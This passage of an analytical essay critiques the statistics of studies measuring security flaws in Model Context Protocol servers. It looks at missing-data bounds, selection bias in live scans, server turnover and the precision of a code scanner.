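Some listings may not belong in the population. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 7,223 of the 16,646 servers listed on the marketplace MCP.so and 3,765 of the 14,280 on MCP Market were valid entries. An empty listing can't harm anyone, so researchers should remove it from the denominator instead of counting it as missing. If half of the 16,805 listings without a result were empty, the worst-case bounds would be 22% to 88%.

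### Testing more of the missing servers

More data can replace some of these assumptions. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, recorded why servers could not be tested. He drew 400 at random from 7,258 active servers in the official MCP registry that run locally and come from the npm package library, then tried to start each one once, without making repairs or supplying credentials. 195 (48.8%) started, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and 2 were unavailable.

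Of 24 hand-picked servers, 16 started (66.7%). Afsar presents the 17.9-point gap as the size of the bias from hand-picking. But with only 24 servers, the Wilson interval runs from 47% to 82%, so chance could explain the gap.

Researchers can sometimes repair servers that fail to start. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to do this and, according to Afsar, made 37,288 of 64,611 servers testable. Code analysis doesn't need a running server, so a team could in principle apply it to the 2,416 servers that failed to start.

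Following up a random sample of the missing servers would take even less work. Suppose a team picks 200 of the 16,805 and gets results for 180 through repairs, borrowed credentials and help from developers. The share of the catalogue about which nothing is known would fall from 80% to about 8%, with some sampling error.

All these bounds are for flags, which are not confirmed vulnerabilities. Huang and colleagues ran a selection of the flagged tools in a test environment and confirmed 150 instances. An instance is one tool tested under one security policy, so these come from at most 150 servers. The lower bound for confirmed vulnerabilities is therefore at most 0.7% of the catalogue, compared with 13.4% for flags. Most of the other flags are unconfirmed because nobody ran the tools, but Afsar also reports that, in a study by Chen and colleagues, fewer than half of a sample of alerts from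 MCP scanners passed a manual check.

### Live servers

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, started from servers running on the internet. In four rounds in July 2026, he searched eleven sources, including package registries, security-certificate logs and internet-wide scanners. He confirmed 640 live servers by exchanging an opening message with each, and put 414 of them through security tests. The main results have different denominators:

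| Result | Count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Server doesn't use OAuth | 380 (91.8%) | 414 tested servers |
| Server offers tools without asking for any credential | 106 (22.8%) | 464 servers confirmed in the third round |
| Server gone three days later | 193 (41.6%) | The same 464 |
| Tool can run system commands without authentication | 687 | Tools on the 640 servers, total not given |
| Vulnerability confirmed by hand | 68 | Flaws found in testing the 414, not a count of servers |

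OAuth is a standard way for users to log in and grant an application limited access. A server without it may still require a key, so the 91.8% is not the share of servers open to anyone, although Padilla at one point calls it the rate of unauthenticated servers.

Padilla argues that accurate prevalence estimates require measuring the live population, because curated samples and code repositories give biased estimates. This is a reasonable argument for authentication, because the code may not reveal whether an operator has turned on a login on the running server.

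But live studies lose servers too, and here the losses are related to the result. A server that answered the opening message with an authentication error wasn't counted as confirmed, so the 91.8% covers only servers that accepted that message without authentication. Servers with OAuth are among the most likely to reject it, so the figure is probably too high for internet-facing servers in general.

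A further 226 confirmed servers went untested because they rejected the probes, gave malformed replies or had gone offline. Padilla writes that he cannot bound the resulting bias, but the worst-case formula puts the share of the 640 servers without OAuth between 59.4% and 94.7%. For the roughly 21,000 public endpoints that the scanning company Censys had identified by May, the same calculation gives a range of 2% to almost 100%.

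Other live studies also show that the method of finding servers matters. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected systems and confirmed 7,973 live servers among 28,715 candidates. These included servers that require credentials, and 69.5% lacked OAuth. Two researchers checked 100 of the confirmed servers and found that one was not an MCP server.

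Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 addresses from two registries and reached 76. Of these, 63 required authentication, 7 were open and 6 failed to connect properly. The hosting platform made a large difference. On Smithery, 53 of the 56 reachable servers required authentication and none were open. Of the 20 reachable servers from the official registry, 10 required authentication and 7 were open.

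The share of live servers that require no credential is 9% in Sohail's study, 23% in Padilla's third round and 41% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. These shares differ even though all three studies measured live servers, so live measurement alone doesn't remove selection bias.

Sohail also points out that authentication both protects servers and hides them from scanners. He could check only the seven open servers for malicious tool descriptions, and all seven passed. Seven clean results are compatible with a true rate of malicious descriptions of up to 35% among open servers, and they are no evidence about the 63 servers behind a login.

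Turnover also complicates live measurement. In Padilla's third round, 41 servers had a critical rating. Three days later, 9 of them (22%) had disappeared, compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). The share of live servers rated critical rose from 8.8% to 11.8%, largely because servers without that rating disappeared faster. A snapshot measures what is exposed on the day, but it would overstate the critical share among all servers deployed during the month, because it is more likely to miss short-lived servers.

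Live scans also can't reach servers that run only on users' own computers. In Afsar's count of the official registry in August 2026, 43.6% of servers were available only for local installation, 49.7% only as remote services and 5.1% as both. Repository studies such as the one by Huang and colleagues mostly cover local servers, while live studies mostly cover remote ones. Which type of study is less biased depends on which servers are being asked about, and neither represents all MCP servers.

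### 124 confirmed findings out of 150

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, avoided the start-up problem by analysing code without running it. They collected 17,972 project records and removed those without a working link or a recognisable server (3,699), without tools (3,450) or listed twice (702). These exclusions are mostly harmless, since a server without tools can't have a flawed tool. Their scanner produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws on the remaining 10,121 servers, some in single tools and some in chains of tools that are risky only in combination.

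To check the scanner, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, stratified by source and programming language. The scanner had produced 150 reports on these servers, and analysts reproduced the reported effect for 124 of them in an isolated environment, a precision of 82.7%. The researchers' 95% interval, 76.7% to 88.7%, comes from repeatedly redrawing the 150 reports at random.

That procedure ignores clustering within servers. The 19 confirmed chains, for example, came from nine servers. If the design effect were 2, the Wilson interval would run from about 73% to 90%. Resampling whole servers instead of reports would account for the actual clustering.

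The 26 unconfirmed reports aren't all false alarms, because some needed logins or storage services that the analysts didn't have. In that respect, the 82.7% confirmation rate is a minimum for the sample. It may not apply to the largest servers. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of the chain reports in the full collection but none of those in the sample. The sample also averaged 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the full collection.

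Precision also leaves out flaws that the scanner missed, because the analysts checked only what it had reported. With its filters switched off, the scanner produced 519 reports on the same 100 servers, and the analysts confirmed 168, including all 124 confirmed earlier. The standard version therefore found at most 74% of the real flaws, and probably fewer. A competing scanner found 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that the standard version had missed, though some may be among the 44 that appeared only with the filters off.

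Zha and colleagues rightly warn against reading their 27,123 reports as a measure of prevalence. Multiplying that number by the precision would estimate how many findings are real, but not how many servers they affect. The random sample of 100 servers could be used to estimate that, but the researchers publish the necessary count only for chains. Nine of the 100 servers had at least one confirmed chain, which gives a Wilson interval of 4.8% to 16.2% for the share of the 10,121 servers with a chain flaw that this method can find and confirm.
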